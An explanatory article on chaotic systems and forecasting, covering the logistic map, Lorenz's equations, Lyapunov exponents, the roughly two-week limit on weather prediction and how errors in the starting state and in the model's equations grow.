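# Why small errors in the starting state or the model become large prediction errors in chaotic systems

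## What a chaotic system is and how it behaves

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, with no element of chance, but nobody can predict it in detail for long because small differences grow. Two copies of the system that start out almost alike soon behave quite differently, so a forecast that starts from a slightly inaccurate measurement or uses slightly inaccurate equations eventually goes badly wrong. The weather is the best-known example. *The Essence of Chaos* (Lorenz, 1993) gives others, such as a flag flapping in the wind and a ball rolling through a pinball machine. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) traces the subject back to the late 1880s, when the French mathematician Henri Poincaré found the same behaviour in the motion of three bodies under gravity. Many of his contemporaries dismissed it as a pathology, and the field took shape only in the last quarter of the twentieth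 century.

The target system is the real system whose behaviour someone wants to predict, such as the atmosphere. The forecast model is the simplified set of rules that the forecaster uses in its place.

### The logistic map

The basic vocabulary is easiest to learn on an example with a single number. Take any number x between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 − x, and multiply the result by 4. Then do the same to the answer, and so on. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map and write it

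x → 4x(1−x).

Starting from 0.3, the rule x → 4x(1 − x) gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.99434496. The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the rules, determines what the system does next. Here the state is a single number. A swinging pendulum's state is two numbers, the position and velocity of the bob, and a large weather model's state is millions. The sequence of states from a given start is called a trajectory. The rule is deterministic, meaning each state has exactly one successor.

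The table follows two trajectories of the logistic map that start a millionth apart.

| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 0.996854 | 0.171088 | 0.83 |

The two trajectories are hard to tell apart for the first ten steps. By step 20 they lie at opposite ends of the range, and from then on neither can be used to predict the other. This is sensitive dependence, in which starting states can be arbitrarily close and still lead to widely different later states. The prediction horizon is the time until the error exceeds what the forecast's purpose allows. If an error of up to a tenth is acceptable, one trajectory can be used to predict the other through step 17.

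Changing the multiplier changes the long-run behaviour. With 2 in place of 4, every trajectory that starts strictly between 0 and 1 approaches 0.5. With 3.2, almost every trajectory ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. The attractor is the set of states that trajectories settle into in the long run. For a multiplier of 2 it is a single point, and for 3.2 it is a pair of points. For 4, trajectories keep wandering over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the attractor is the interval itself.

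Although a chaotic trajectory wanders, the fraction of its time spent in each part of the attractor settles to a fixed value in the long run. These fractions, and the averages that follow from them, are its long-run statistics. For example, a typical trajectory of the logistic map spends a third of its steps below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75, and its average is 0.5. Both trajectories in the table have these same long-run statistics, even though their values no longer agree after step 20.

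Some trajectories are not typical. The state 0.75 maps to itself, so a trajectory that starts there stays there, and one that starts at 0.5 goes to 1, then to 0, and stays at 0. There are infinitely many such starting states, but the probability of picking one at random is zero. Lorenz compares it to the chance that an infinitely sharp dart lands exactly on the diagonal of a square board. A trajectory that starts very close to 0.75, but not exactly there, soon moves away.

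Suppose the forecaster knows only that the start lies between 0.3 and 0.300001. She can run forecasts from a thousand starts in that range. A collection of forecasts from slightly different starts is called an ensemble, and its spread estimates the uncertainty. At step 10 the thousand states lie within about 0.0005 of one another. By step 25 they have scattered over the whole interval, with roughly a third of them below 0.25, and the ensemble provides no more information than the long-run statistics, which were available before any measurement. Weather services also use ensembles to estimate uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008, revised 2024) gives the example that if rain in Washington tomorrow appears in 30% of the runs, the forecast is a 30% chance of rain.

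### Lorenz's restarted computation

Lorenz discovered sensitive dependence by accident while studying statistical weather forecasting. In the late 1950s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wanted to test a belief then common among statistical forecasters that linear formulas, which predict tomorrow's weather as a weighted sum of today's measurements, could do as well as any other method. He planned to generate artificial weather from nonlinear equations and see how well the best linear formulas could forecast it. He needed weather that did not repeat itself, since anyone can forecast a repeating record by copying the previous cycle. After many failures, he found it in a set of twelve equations, once he made the heating of the simulated atmosphere vary with longitude as well as latitude.

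Lorenz's computer took about a minute to simulate a day of weather. He had it print the twelve variables to only three decimal places so that they would fit on one line. To examine part of the run in more detail, he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout, and restarted it. An hour later it had simulated about two months, and the numbers were nothing like those of the first run. He suspected a faulty vacuum tube, but the printouts showed no sudden break. The new run matched the old one at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several units, then in the place before that. The differences doubled about every four simulated days, until all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month. The computer was working properly, but it calculated with more digits than it printed, so Lorenz had restarted it from rounded numbers.

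Retellings often add a figure that is missing from Lorenz's own account of the restart in his book. APS, the American Physical Society, gives the stored number as .506127, and Plus Magazine says Lorenz typed 0.506 instead. Whatever the digits were, the two runs used the same equations and constants, so only the rounding could have made them diverge. The accident could not show whether the real atmosphere behaves like the model's twelve invented equations. Lorenz saw at once that, if it does, long-range forecasting is impossible, because no weather station measures temperature and wind to three decimal places.

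### The equations of 1963

Twelve equations were too many to show exactly what was going on, and Lorenz looked for a smaller set. In 1961 his colleague Barry Saltzman showed him seven equations for convection, the overturning of a fluid that is warm at the bottom and cool at the top. One of their solutions refused to settle down, and in that solution four of the seven variables soon became very small. Lorenz kept the other three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, wrote them in this form, apart from the order of the terms:

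dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Each line gives the rate at which one variable is changing. X is the strength of the overturning motion, and its sign gives the direction in which the fluid turns. Y is proportional to the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid. When X and Y have the same sign, warm fluid is rising and cold fluid is sinking. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a straight-line decrease between bottom and top. The constant σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its capacity to conduct heat, b depends on the proportions of the rolling cells, and r is the strength of the heating relative to the level at which the fluid first begins to turn. Lorenz used σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28.

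The fluid's behaviour depends on the strength of the heating, represented by r. When r is below 1, the fluid stays at rest. Above 1, it can turn over at a constant rate in either direction. Above about 24.74, this steady turning also becomes unstable, which is why Lorenz chose 28. He started the computation close to the state of rest. The motion grew, overshot steady turning, came near it, and then oscillated around it more and more widely for about 1,500 steps. After that, the fluid reversed direction repeatedly at irregular intervals.

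In three dimensions the trajectory traces two extremely thin wings, which form the attractor and which later readers likened to a butterfly. According to Lorenz, any small volume of starting states shrinks to 0.00007 of its size in one circuit of a wing, although it stretches in one direction as it flattens. Motter and Campbell give the attractor a dimension of about 2.06, slightly more than a surface's 2.

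The equations describe a real fluid poorly. Lorenz warned that, with so few terms kept, their solutions could not be expected to resemble those of the full fluid equations when convection is strong. Caltech's *The Lorenz Model* cites a calculation by Curry in which the chaos disappears once enough terms are kept, as long as the flow stays two-dimensional, and another by McLaughlin and Martin in which chaos returns in three dimensions. Lorenz found the equations partly by luck, because Saltzman had set σ at 10, roughly right for water. If Saltzman had chosen 1, a natural value for air, the three equations would have given a repeating motion and Lorenz would have had no reason to pick them out. They are useful because they are a small set of exactly known rules in which anyone can observe sensitive dependence.

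### Irregular in detail, orderly on average

The logistic map and the three equations both follow fixed rules and stay within bounds. In the map, x never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, and in the equations, the fluid never turns faster than some limit. Neither system settles into a cycle, but their averages are steady. Lorenz remarked that people who study turbulence often confine themselves to its statistics, because these are regular when the details are not, but that weather forecasters cannot. They must predict details such as where a particular storm will be on Thursday.

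Differences can keep growing inside a fixed space because chaotic rules stretch and then fold it. The logistic map stretches the lower half of its interval, from 0 to 0.5, over the whole range from 0 to 1, and then lays the upper half over the same range in reverse, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both land on 0.64. Stretching moves nearby states apart, and folding brings them back within bounds, often next to states that were previously far from them.

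Lorenz also showed that small differences must grow in a bounded system that does not repeat itself exactly or almost exactly, provided its state is a finite list of numbers. Such a system must eventually come back very close to an earlier state, because a bounded region has room for only finitely many states that are all at least a given distance apart. If small differences did not grow, the system would then stay close to its own past and keep repeating itself, exactly or almost exactly, forever. The theorem allows an exception for trajectories that are still settling down, but Lorenz thought these unlikely to occur in real fluids. The result is useful because irregularity is much easier to observe than sensitive dependence. For example, we can listen for a rhythm in a flag's flapping, but we cannot restart the flag from almost the same shape.

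The atmosphere shows no sign of repeating itself, so the argument implies that no method can forecast it precisely far enough into the future unless its present state is known exactly. The argument does not establish how far that is, and Lorenz wrote in 1963 that it might be a few days or a few centuries.

### Randomness, complication and runaway growth

Chaotic systems look random. For example, if we record "heads" whenever the logistic map is above 0.5 and "tails" whenever it is below, the trajectory from 0.3 begins tails, heads, heads, heads, tails, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads. From a typical start, a long record of this sort has the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin. But the map is deterministic, so only one thing can happen next, whereas Lorenz defines a random process as one in which more than one thing can. Two runs of the map from exactly 0.3 therefore give identical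 records. Even a slightly wrong start allows some good forecasts, 17 of them in the example above, while knowing the last toss of a coin doesn't help predict the next. Real systems always contain a little true randomness, from sources such as stray air currents. Lorenz would still call such a system chaotic if it would continue to look random without those influences.

A system's complexity does not determine whether it is chaotic. The logistic map can be chaotic even though it has only one variable and its equation fits on one line. Motter and Campbell explain that a frictionless system is free of chaos if it has as many independent conserved quantities, such as energy, as it has independent ways of moving. A chain of weights joined by ideal springs meets that condition, however many weights it has.

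A system can also amplify errors exponentially without being chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the rule that multiplies a number by a constant at every step, for example x → 1.1x. Two starts at 0.5 and 0.500001 move apart exponentially. After a hundred steps, the states have reached about 6,890 and the gap between them is 0.014, but this is still two parts in a million, the same relative error as at the start. The trajectory grows toward infinity and never returns to its earlier values. In a chaotic system, the states stay within a limited range, so a growing error eventually becomes as large as that range.

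Examples like this one are part of why no exact definition of chaos is generally accepted. The definition most popular among scientists requires a positive Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which very close trajectories separate, and x → 1.1x meets that requirement. For forecasting, it is enough to define a chaotic system as one that is deterministic, stays within bounds, does not settle into repetition, and shows sensitive dependence.

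### Where forecast errors come from

Errors in the starting state, the rules or the arithmetic can make a forecast of such a system go wrong. Initial-condition error is the difference between the true starting state and the one given to the forecast model. Lorenz's rounded numbers were an error of this kind, since both of his runs used the same equations. Model error is a difference between the forecast model's rules and the target system's, such as using a multiplier of 3.99 in the logistic map when the true value is 4.

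Arithmetic error arises because a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds at every step, which can have a drastic effect over a long run. A machine that stored x to six decimal places would have just over a million possible states, so any trajectory of the logistic map would eventually return to an earlier state and cycle from then on, which the true trajectory typically never does. Lorenz noted the same of his own computations, but added that it hardly matters when there are far more possible states than steps. Motter and Campbell also cite shadowing as a reason to trust computed trajectories. A computed trajectory soon departs from the true one with the same start, but over any chosen stretch of time it stays close to the true trajectory from some other start nearby, so the rounding is in effect a small error in the starting state.

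Better instruments reduce initial-condition error and extra digits reduce arithmetic error, but neither corrects wrong equations. An ensemble of forecasts from different starting states doesn't account for wrong equations either, because its members can agree closely and all be wrong if they share the same equations.

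## How a small error in the starting state grows

A forecaster who knows how fast a system amplifies small differences can estimate how long a forecast from an imperfect starting state will stay useful. For the logistic map, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. Applied to the atmosphere, the same arithmetic gives unrealistically short forecast horizons. It also implies that a better measurement always extends the forecast by a worthwhile amount. Lorenz came to doubt that implication in 1969.

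### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

At each step, the logistic map multiplies a very small error by |4 − 8x|, the steepness of its graph at the current state x. For the trajectory starting at 0.3, the first five factors are 1.60, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95 and 3.82. Their product is about 20, so a starting error of 0.000001 should become 0.00002 by step 5, as it did in the table above. The error shrinks when x is between 3/8 and 5/8, which happens at about one step in six on a typical trajectory, and elsewhere it grows by a factor of up to 4.

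Because the factors multiply, the useful average is that of their logarithms. The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the long-run average of ln|4 − 8x| along a typical trajectory. In t steps, an error δ grows to roughly

δ e^(λt).

For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, about 0.69, so errors double at each step on average. If we write x as sin²θ, the next state is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles θ and any error in it.

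A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as there are numbers in its state. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, describes how a small sphere of starting states turns into an ellipsoid, with each axis stretching or shrinking at the rate of one exponent. The fastest-stretching axis soon accounts for nearly all of the error, which is why "the Lyapunov exponent" usually means the largest one. In Lorenz's three equations, the largest exponent is about 0.9 per unit of time.

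To find the prediction horizon T, we set the grown error equal to Δ, the largest error that the forecast's purpose allows, and solve for the time:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If the starting error is 10⁻⁶ and the tolerance is 0.1, the tolerance is 100,000 times the error. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 11.5, and dividing it by 0.69 gives an estimate of about 17 steps. In the actual run, the difference reached 0.071 at step 16, shrank to 0.027 at step 17 because both trajectories had just passed close to 0.5, and exceeded 0.1 at step 18.

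The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the starting accuracy, so long forecasts need a very accurate start. If the forecaster reduces the starting error from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹, she gains only about 10 steps. To double her original horizon, she would need to reduce the error to 10⁻¹¹, a hundred-thousandth of its original size. Accepting errors of 0.2 instead of 0.1 adds only one step. Each halving of the starting error also adds one step, so by this formula she can forecast as far ahead as she likes if she can measure the start accurately enough.

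### Where the formula stops holding

Strictly, the formula holds only when both δ and Δ are infinitesimal. In the example above, it predicts an error of 34 at step 25, although no two states of the map differ by more than 1. The real error stops growing once the two trajectories are unrelated. Two states picked at random from the map's long-run distribution differ by about 0.4 on average, so a tolerance is meaningful only if it is well below 0.4.

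Growth also varies from one starting state to another, because λ is an average over the whole attractor. Boffetta and colleagues measured the horizon repeatedly in Lorenz's three equations. With the usual heating, r = 28, it averaged 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of 1.8. With r = 166.3, the average fell to 8.2 but the standard deviation rose to 4.4, and some forecasts lasted far longer than the average. Ziehmann-Schlumbohm, Fraedrich and Smith (1995), in *Ein internes Vorhersagbarkeitsexperiment im Lorenz-Modell*, concluded that an average doubling time need not be typical, and that forecasters should find out which starting states are predictable. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with a small ring of starting states on Lorenz's attractor. From one position the ring doesn't grow at all, while from another, almost midway between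 the wings, it spreads until the forecast is useless. The spread of weather services' ensembles, typically of 50 forecasts, is therefore small on some days and large on others.

The formula is least accurate when a system combines fast and slow processes. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of a point in a plane that rotates by a fixed angle at every step, which is predictable by itself, coupled to the logistic map. At each step, the map shifts the point by an amount proportional to the map's value x, with a coefficient of only 10⁻⁵. The combined system is chaotic, and its Lyapunov exponent is still close to ln 2. For a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the map, the formula predicts that the error will reach 0.1 in about 30 steps, which is right for the map but too short by a factor of millions for the rotating point. Once the map's error has saturated, the shifts in the two runs are unrelated,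 and their differences add up like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of time. The point's error therefore takes on the order of a hundred million steps to reach 0.1. Similarly, an asteroid in the gravitational field of two planets can move chaotically while the planets, which it hardly disturbs, remain predictable for a very long time.

Air behaves like this over a much larger range of scales. In turbulence, λ is roughly one divided by the time the smallest eddies take to turn over (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*). For a wind of 10 metres per second and turbulence a kilometre across, the paper's scaling formulas give a turnover time of about three thousandths of a second and a speed of about 6 centimetres per second for those eddies. If errors kept growing at the rate λ even after they were no longer tiny, an error of a millimetre per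 second in a wind forecast would grow to a metre per second in a fiftieth of a second, whereas large weather patterns are predictable for about ten days.

The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, λ(δ), solves this problem by measuring growth at a chosen error size. A researcher starts two trajectories a distance δ apart, records how long the distance takes to double, repeats this many times, and divides ln 2 by the average doubling time. As δ becomes very small, the result approaches the ordinary exponent. Boffetta and colleagues measured the exponent in a simplified simulation of turbulence with one variable for each size of eddy. The growth rate was constant for the smallest errors and fell roughly as 1/δ² for larger ones, so a large error grew at about a quarter of the rate of one half its size.

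### Why each finer grid buys less time

Small errors doubled in two to four days in weather models of the mid-1970s, according to Lorenz (1975). If the atmosphere followed the horizon formula with a doubling time of three days, each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by three days, and reducing it a thousandfold would extend the forecast by about a month.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that in some fluid systems two slightly different states become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, and that making the initial difference smaller does not lengthen this time. An observer could not tell such a system from one with real chance in it, even though its equations are deterministic. Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is such a system. With the constants he chose, the motions of individual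 cumulus clouds are predictable for about an hour, those of ordinary weather systems for a few days, and the largest motions for a few weeks. He presented the idea informally in a 1972 talk titled "Predictability: Does the Flap of a Butterfly's Wings in Brazil Set Off a ..."

Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double in about three days. Errors in the clouds inside the storm double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. The scales interact, so an error in the eddies spoils the clouds and then the storm. Palmer works out the consequence for a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometres wide and treats the air in each box as uniform. Assume that its forecasts of large storms are good for seven days, and that the lack of detail inside the boxes is the only source of error. Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to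 smaller scales, and the forecaster gains the time it takes to climb back up to the old ones. But if errors on the newly resolved scales grow twice as fast, that takes only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 days = 14 days.

| Width of the boxes | Length of a good forecast |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 days |
| 5 km | 10.5 days |
| 2.5 km | 12.25 days |
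| 1.25 km | 13.1 days |
| about 10 m | 13.99 days |
| infinitely small | 14 days |

In Lorenz's 1963 equations, the same calculation gives a sum with no limit. The fluid turns over on only one scale, and very small errors all grow at the same average rate, so each halving of the starting error adds about 0.77 time units to the prediction time. Measured in multiples of that time, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + ….

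The 14-day limit depends on Palmer's numbers, particularly his assumption that errors half the size grow exactly twice as fast. The standard theory of turbulence, due to Andrei Kolmogorov, implies that an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size to the power 2/3. Each halving then multiplies the added time by 0.63, so starting from the same seven days gives a limit of about 19 days. The sum still converges, so the argument for a finite limit holds.

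The finite-size exponent leads to the same conclusion. If an error grows at the rate λ(δ) = C/δ², where C is a constant, then the square of the error increases steadily with time, and it reaches a tolerance Δ after

T = (Δ² − δ₀²) / 2C,

where δ₀ is the starting error. However small δ₀ becomes, T never exceeds Δ²/2C. With a constant λ, by contrast, T grows without bound as δ₀ shrinks. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) describes turbulence as passing through both regimes, first exponential growth and then growth as a power of time. Lorenz looked for the change in real weather by comparing pairs of days on which the atmosphere had been in similar states. Poor matches should have drifted apart more slowly, in relative terms, than excellent ones. But he estimated that excellent matches would take an impractically long time to turn up, so the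 evidence has come mostly from simulations.

Whether there is a finite limit to how far ahead a flow can be predicted depends on how its energy is divided among its scales. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so that a large k means a small scale. If the energy falls off as k⁻ᵖ, the turnover time of an eddy varies as k to the power (p − 3)/2. Kolmogorov's theory gives p = 5/3, so small eddies turn over faster than large ones. If p is 3, eddies of all sizes take equally long, each halving of the grid spacing extends the forecast by the same amount of time, and there is no finite limit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2017) therefore gives p < 3 as the condition for a finite limit.

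The atmosphere's energy falls off with wavenumber k roughly as k⁻³ at large scales and as k^(−5/3) at scales below about 400 kilometres. Leung found in simplified turbulence models that the steep large-scale range substantially damps the fast growth of errors at the larger scales of the shallower range. Global weather models may therefore show that fast growth only once they resolve scales of a few kilometres.

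Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a 5/3 spectrum, and *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* calls this the main objection to his model. The objection affects his numbers more than his general argument, because simulations with full weather models have since also produced a finite limit on predictability.

### What remains unproven

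The Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid motion, are deterministic, so a perfect starting state would give a perfect forecast for as long as the equations have a unique solution. Lorenz's argument suggests that the forecast horizon stays near two weeks as the starting error shrinks toward zero, then jumps to infinity when the error is exactly zero. Physicists call this a singular limit. Palmer illustrates it with the physicist Michael Berry's example of finding part of a maggot in an apple you have bitten. The smaller the part that is left, the more of the maggot you have eaten, but if you find no maggot, you may have eaten none.

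As of 2024, when Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations behave this way. He connected the question to whether the equations always have smooth and unique solutions, which is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems.

Viscosity smooths away eddies smaller than a fraction of a millimetre. An error weaker than the smallest surviving eddies grows exponentially again, and the formula with the logarithm applies again. In principle, then, making the starting state more accurate keeps extending the forecast. But according to the formula of Valadão and colleagues, with the wind and turbulence given above, a forecaster who had already reached that level of accuracy would have to divide her starting error by a number with more than 13,000 digits to gain another 100 seconds.

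Even that is physically unattainable, because the random motion of molecules constantly disturbs the air. Boffetta and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist David Ruelle that these disturbances cause observable changes on a scale of centimetres within a few minutes and make the large-scale circulation completely unpredictable after one or two weeks. A proof about the exact equations would therefore answer a mathematical question but would not let forecasters predict further ahead.

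### How far ahead the weather is predictable

The familiar two-week limit originally came from Jule Charney and colleagues, not Lorenz. They reached it in the 1960s by extrapolating from an atmospheric model in which errors doubled in five days. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) used 100 days of ECMWF forecasts to estimate lower and upper bounds on the limit. The skill of the existing forecasts gave the lower bound, and the rate at which forecasts for the same day diverged gave the upper bound. He concluded that ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of that time looked possible.

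Later simulations show how a tiny error spreads across the globe. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages, following a 2007 account by Zhang and colleagues. Errors first grow rapidly where moist air rises and condenses, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two simulations no longer resemble each other. Waves and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the differences outward, and the Earth's rotation organises them into differences in larger wind patterns. In the last stage, these differences grow until they affect even planetary-scale motions. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025) supports the same sequence, with rising moist air dominating the first stage.

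Selz and Craig tested this with ICON, a conventional weather model from Germany. They started five simulations from the weather of 26 June 2021, with differences a thousandth as large as the current uncertainty about the atmosphere's state. In the most detailed version, which had a 2.5-kilometre grid, the energy of the differences grew about a hundred thousandfold in 12 hours, meaning that the differences in wind speed grew roughly 300-fold. The differences were concentrated where it rained. After about two days, they slowed to steady exponential growth, with their energy doubling about once a day.

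To find the limit, they ran 45-day simulations with starting uncertainties ranging from the present level down to a thousandth of it. They counted a forecast as useless once the energy of its error reached a quarter of the saturation level. Down to about a tenth of the present uncertainty, each reduction by a given factor extended the useful forecast by the same amount of time, as the simple formula predicts. Further reductions added less and less time, and the horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days.

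That figure depends on the chosen threshold and on weather from a single starting date. It also comes from simulations with grid spacings of 20 to 80 kilometres, because the 2.5-kilometre version needed too much computing power to run for so long. Tiny errors grew somewhat more slowly at first in the coarser versions, so the true limit may be a little shorter. In other recent simulations, the limit was slightly beyond two weeks. The limit is an average, and Palmer notes that the weather is predictable further ahead on some days than on others.

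Operational forecasts have not yet reached this limit. Their starting errors are so large that the forecasts skip the first two stages, and those errors would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the rapid growth from small scales became the main obstacle. Until then, better measurements will still improve forecasts at the ordinary rate. Durran and Gingrich (2014) reached a compatible result for regional forecasts of two winter storms. They found that the starting errors in their ensembles were greatest at the longest wavelengths, and suggested that large-scale errors may often limit such forecasts even without errors from the smallest eddies.

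*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the two-week limit. The study found starting states from which a machine-learning weather model stayed accurate for more than 30 days. However, Selz and Craig found that none of the AI weather models they tested reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way, so such models provide doubtful evidence about the limit. Shadowing also makes it less surprising that a forecast from some suitably adjusted starting state stays accurate for so long. Forecasts from nearby states may not stay accurate as long, and a forecaster who cannot measure the atmosphere exactly cannot identify the right state in advance.

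## How a small error in the equations grows

A forecast that starts from a perfectly measured state will still be wrong if its equations are slightly wrong. After one step, the predicted state is slightly wrong. That error then grows just as an error in measuring the starting state would, and the equations add a new error at every later step.

Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a constant Λ and that the forecast model then adds an error ε. This ε is its one-step error, the error it makes over a single step from a correct state. If e(n) is the total error after n steps, then

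e(n+1) = Λe(n) + ε.

A starting error e(0) becomes Λe(0) + ε after one step and Λ²e(0) + Λε + ε after two. After n steps the total is

e(n) = Λⁿe(0) + ε(1 + Λ + … + Λⁿ⁻¹) = Λⁿe(0) + ε(Λⁿ − 1)/(Λ − 1).

The first term is the growth of the starting error, and the second is the error from the wrong equations. The table compares the two, in millionths, for a system that doubles errors and one that halves them.

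| Step | Λ = 2, wrong start | Λ = 2, wrong equations | Λ = ½, wrong start | Λ = ½, wrong equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 0.03 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.001 | 1.998 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 131,071 | 0.00001 | 2.000 |

When Λ is 2 and the equations add an error of 10⁻⁶ at each step, the total error passes 0.1 at step 17, the same step as with a starting error of 10⁻⁶. Half of the total comes from the error added in the first step, a quarter from the second and an eighth from the third, so nearly all of it comes from the first few steps. If the start and the equations are both wrong by 10⁻⁶, the combined effect is about the same as that of a starting error of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which shortens the forecast by one step.

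When Λ is ½, the error from wrong equations stays within 2ε however long the forecast runs, because earlier errors shrink as new ones are added. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, observed the same contrast in neural networks trained to predict a system one step ahead. They fed each prediction back in as the next input. In simple linear systems that shrink disturbances, the error soon levelled off. In systems that amplify disturbances, it grew too fast for them to plot.

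The recursion assumes that every step stretches errors equally and that all new errors have the same sign. Neither is true of the logistic map, but the result changes little. Suppose the forecaster uses a multiplier of 3.999996 instead of the true value of 4, which makes each new value too small by one part in a million. Starting from exactly 0.3, her forecast is off by 0.080 at step 16, 0.078 at step 17 and 0.27 at step 18. The error in the earlier run, with the right multiplier and a start of 0.300001, also passed 0.1 at step 18. If Λ is 2 and the one-step errors alternate in sign, they partly cancel and the total is a third as large, but the forecast lasts only two steps longer.

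### When the system's own growth takes over

Boffetta and colleagues studied the effect of a small error in the equations of Lorenz's three-variable system. Their true system had a heating strength r of 45, their forecast model had 45.001, and both started from the same state. At first, only the difference in r drives the two trajectories apart. Once the gap is about as large as the error in r, 0.001, the system's dynamics widen it faster than that error does. From then on, the gap grows at the true system's Lyapunov exponent, about 1.2 per unit of time, as if the forecast had started with an error of about 0.001 in its state.

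They confirmed this over 10,000 repetitions using the finite-size exponent, which measures how fast an error of a chosen size grows. When the gap was larger than 0.001, a forecast and a true trajectory separated at the same rate as two true trajectories. The wrong value of r affected the rate only when the gap was smaller.

The same idea can be written for continuous time. If an error E grows at the rate λE + β, where β is the rate at which the equations add new error, then a forecast from a perfect start reaches a tolerance Δ after

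T = (1/λ) ln(1 + λΔ/β).

Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors of extended atmospheric Lorenz 05*, point out that this time is finite. A forecaster whose equations are wrong therefore gains almost nothing from better measurements once her starting error is well below β/λ.

### Measuring model error in weather forecasts

In a computer experiment, the researcher knows the true equations and can start from the true state. Weather forecasters have neither, and they start from an analysis, which is a best estimate of the atmosphere's state that combines observations with an earlier short-range forecast.

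Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, estimated the model error separately. They restarted the ECMWF forecast model from a fresh analysis every 6 or 24 hours, recorded how far it missed the next analysis, and added up the misses. They called the running total the drift. Earlier misses could not grow, because each run started from a new analysis. The sum takes account of direction, so misses in opposite directions partly cancel.

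The error score combined wind and temperature at all levels of the atmosphere. On this scale, the starting differences in ECMWF's ensembles were typically about 45 units. The drift averaged 138 units after 6 hours and 315 after 24.

The errors the model added on consecutive days pointed in almost unrelated directions, so their total grew like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of time. Errors in ordinary forecasts followed the same curve for about three days, rising steeply and then flattening. Errors in the starting state that double every two and a half days would instead produce a curve that steepens. Orrell and colleagues concluded that model error was the main source of forecast error for the first 72 hours. Errors that had grown from earlier model errors became comparable only after about five days.

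A different starting state might offset part of the drift. If errors neither grow nor shrink, the forecast stays closest to the analysis when it starts half the drift to one side and ends half the drift to the other. Orrell and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, no starting state can be expected to keep the forecast much closer to the analysis than half the drift. With a drift of 138 units after 6 hours, that distance is 69 units, so they estimated that no starting state would keep the forecast within 45 units for more than about four hours. An ensemble of forecasts from different starting states would then drift away from the real weather as a group.

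To test whether a better starting state could make up for coarser equations, researchers treated a finer version of the ECMWF model as the real atmosphere and tried to reproduce its weather with two coarser versions. For each coarser version, they searched for the starting state that gave the smallest error after two days. The smallest errors they found were 114 units for the coarsest version and 82 for the other, so adjusting the start could not make up for the coarser equations. The search might have missed better starting states, but 50 forecasts from the coarsest version also drifted away from the finer model's weather as a group.

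It is less certain how far this result extends to weather forecasts in general, because it rests on a small sample of dates and one way of scoring errors. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of forecast skill, the square-root curve usually fitted for only about a day. Orrell and colleagues considered that measure incomplete, but a forecaster who cares mainly about large weather patterns might prefer it. They also acknowledged that errors in the analysis alone could flatten the error curve, even with a perfect forecast model. Earlier studies had found that switching forecast models could matter less than changing the starting state. Orrell and colleagues replied that two forecast models can agree because both are wrong in similar ways.

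To estimate how ECMWF's model error had changed, Bednář and Kantz later treated each step's model error as a new starting error and fitted the resulting growth curve to forecast records. They calculated that model error fell by 40% between 1987 and 2011, while the growth rate of starting errors increased. Both can happen together because a more detailed forecast model includes small, fast motions that amplify errors quickly. The 40% figure depends on their account of how errors accumulate, since nobody can observe the two kinds of error separately.

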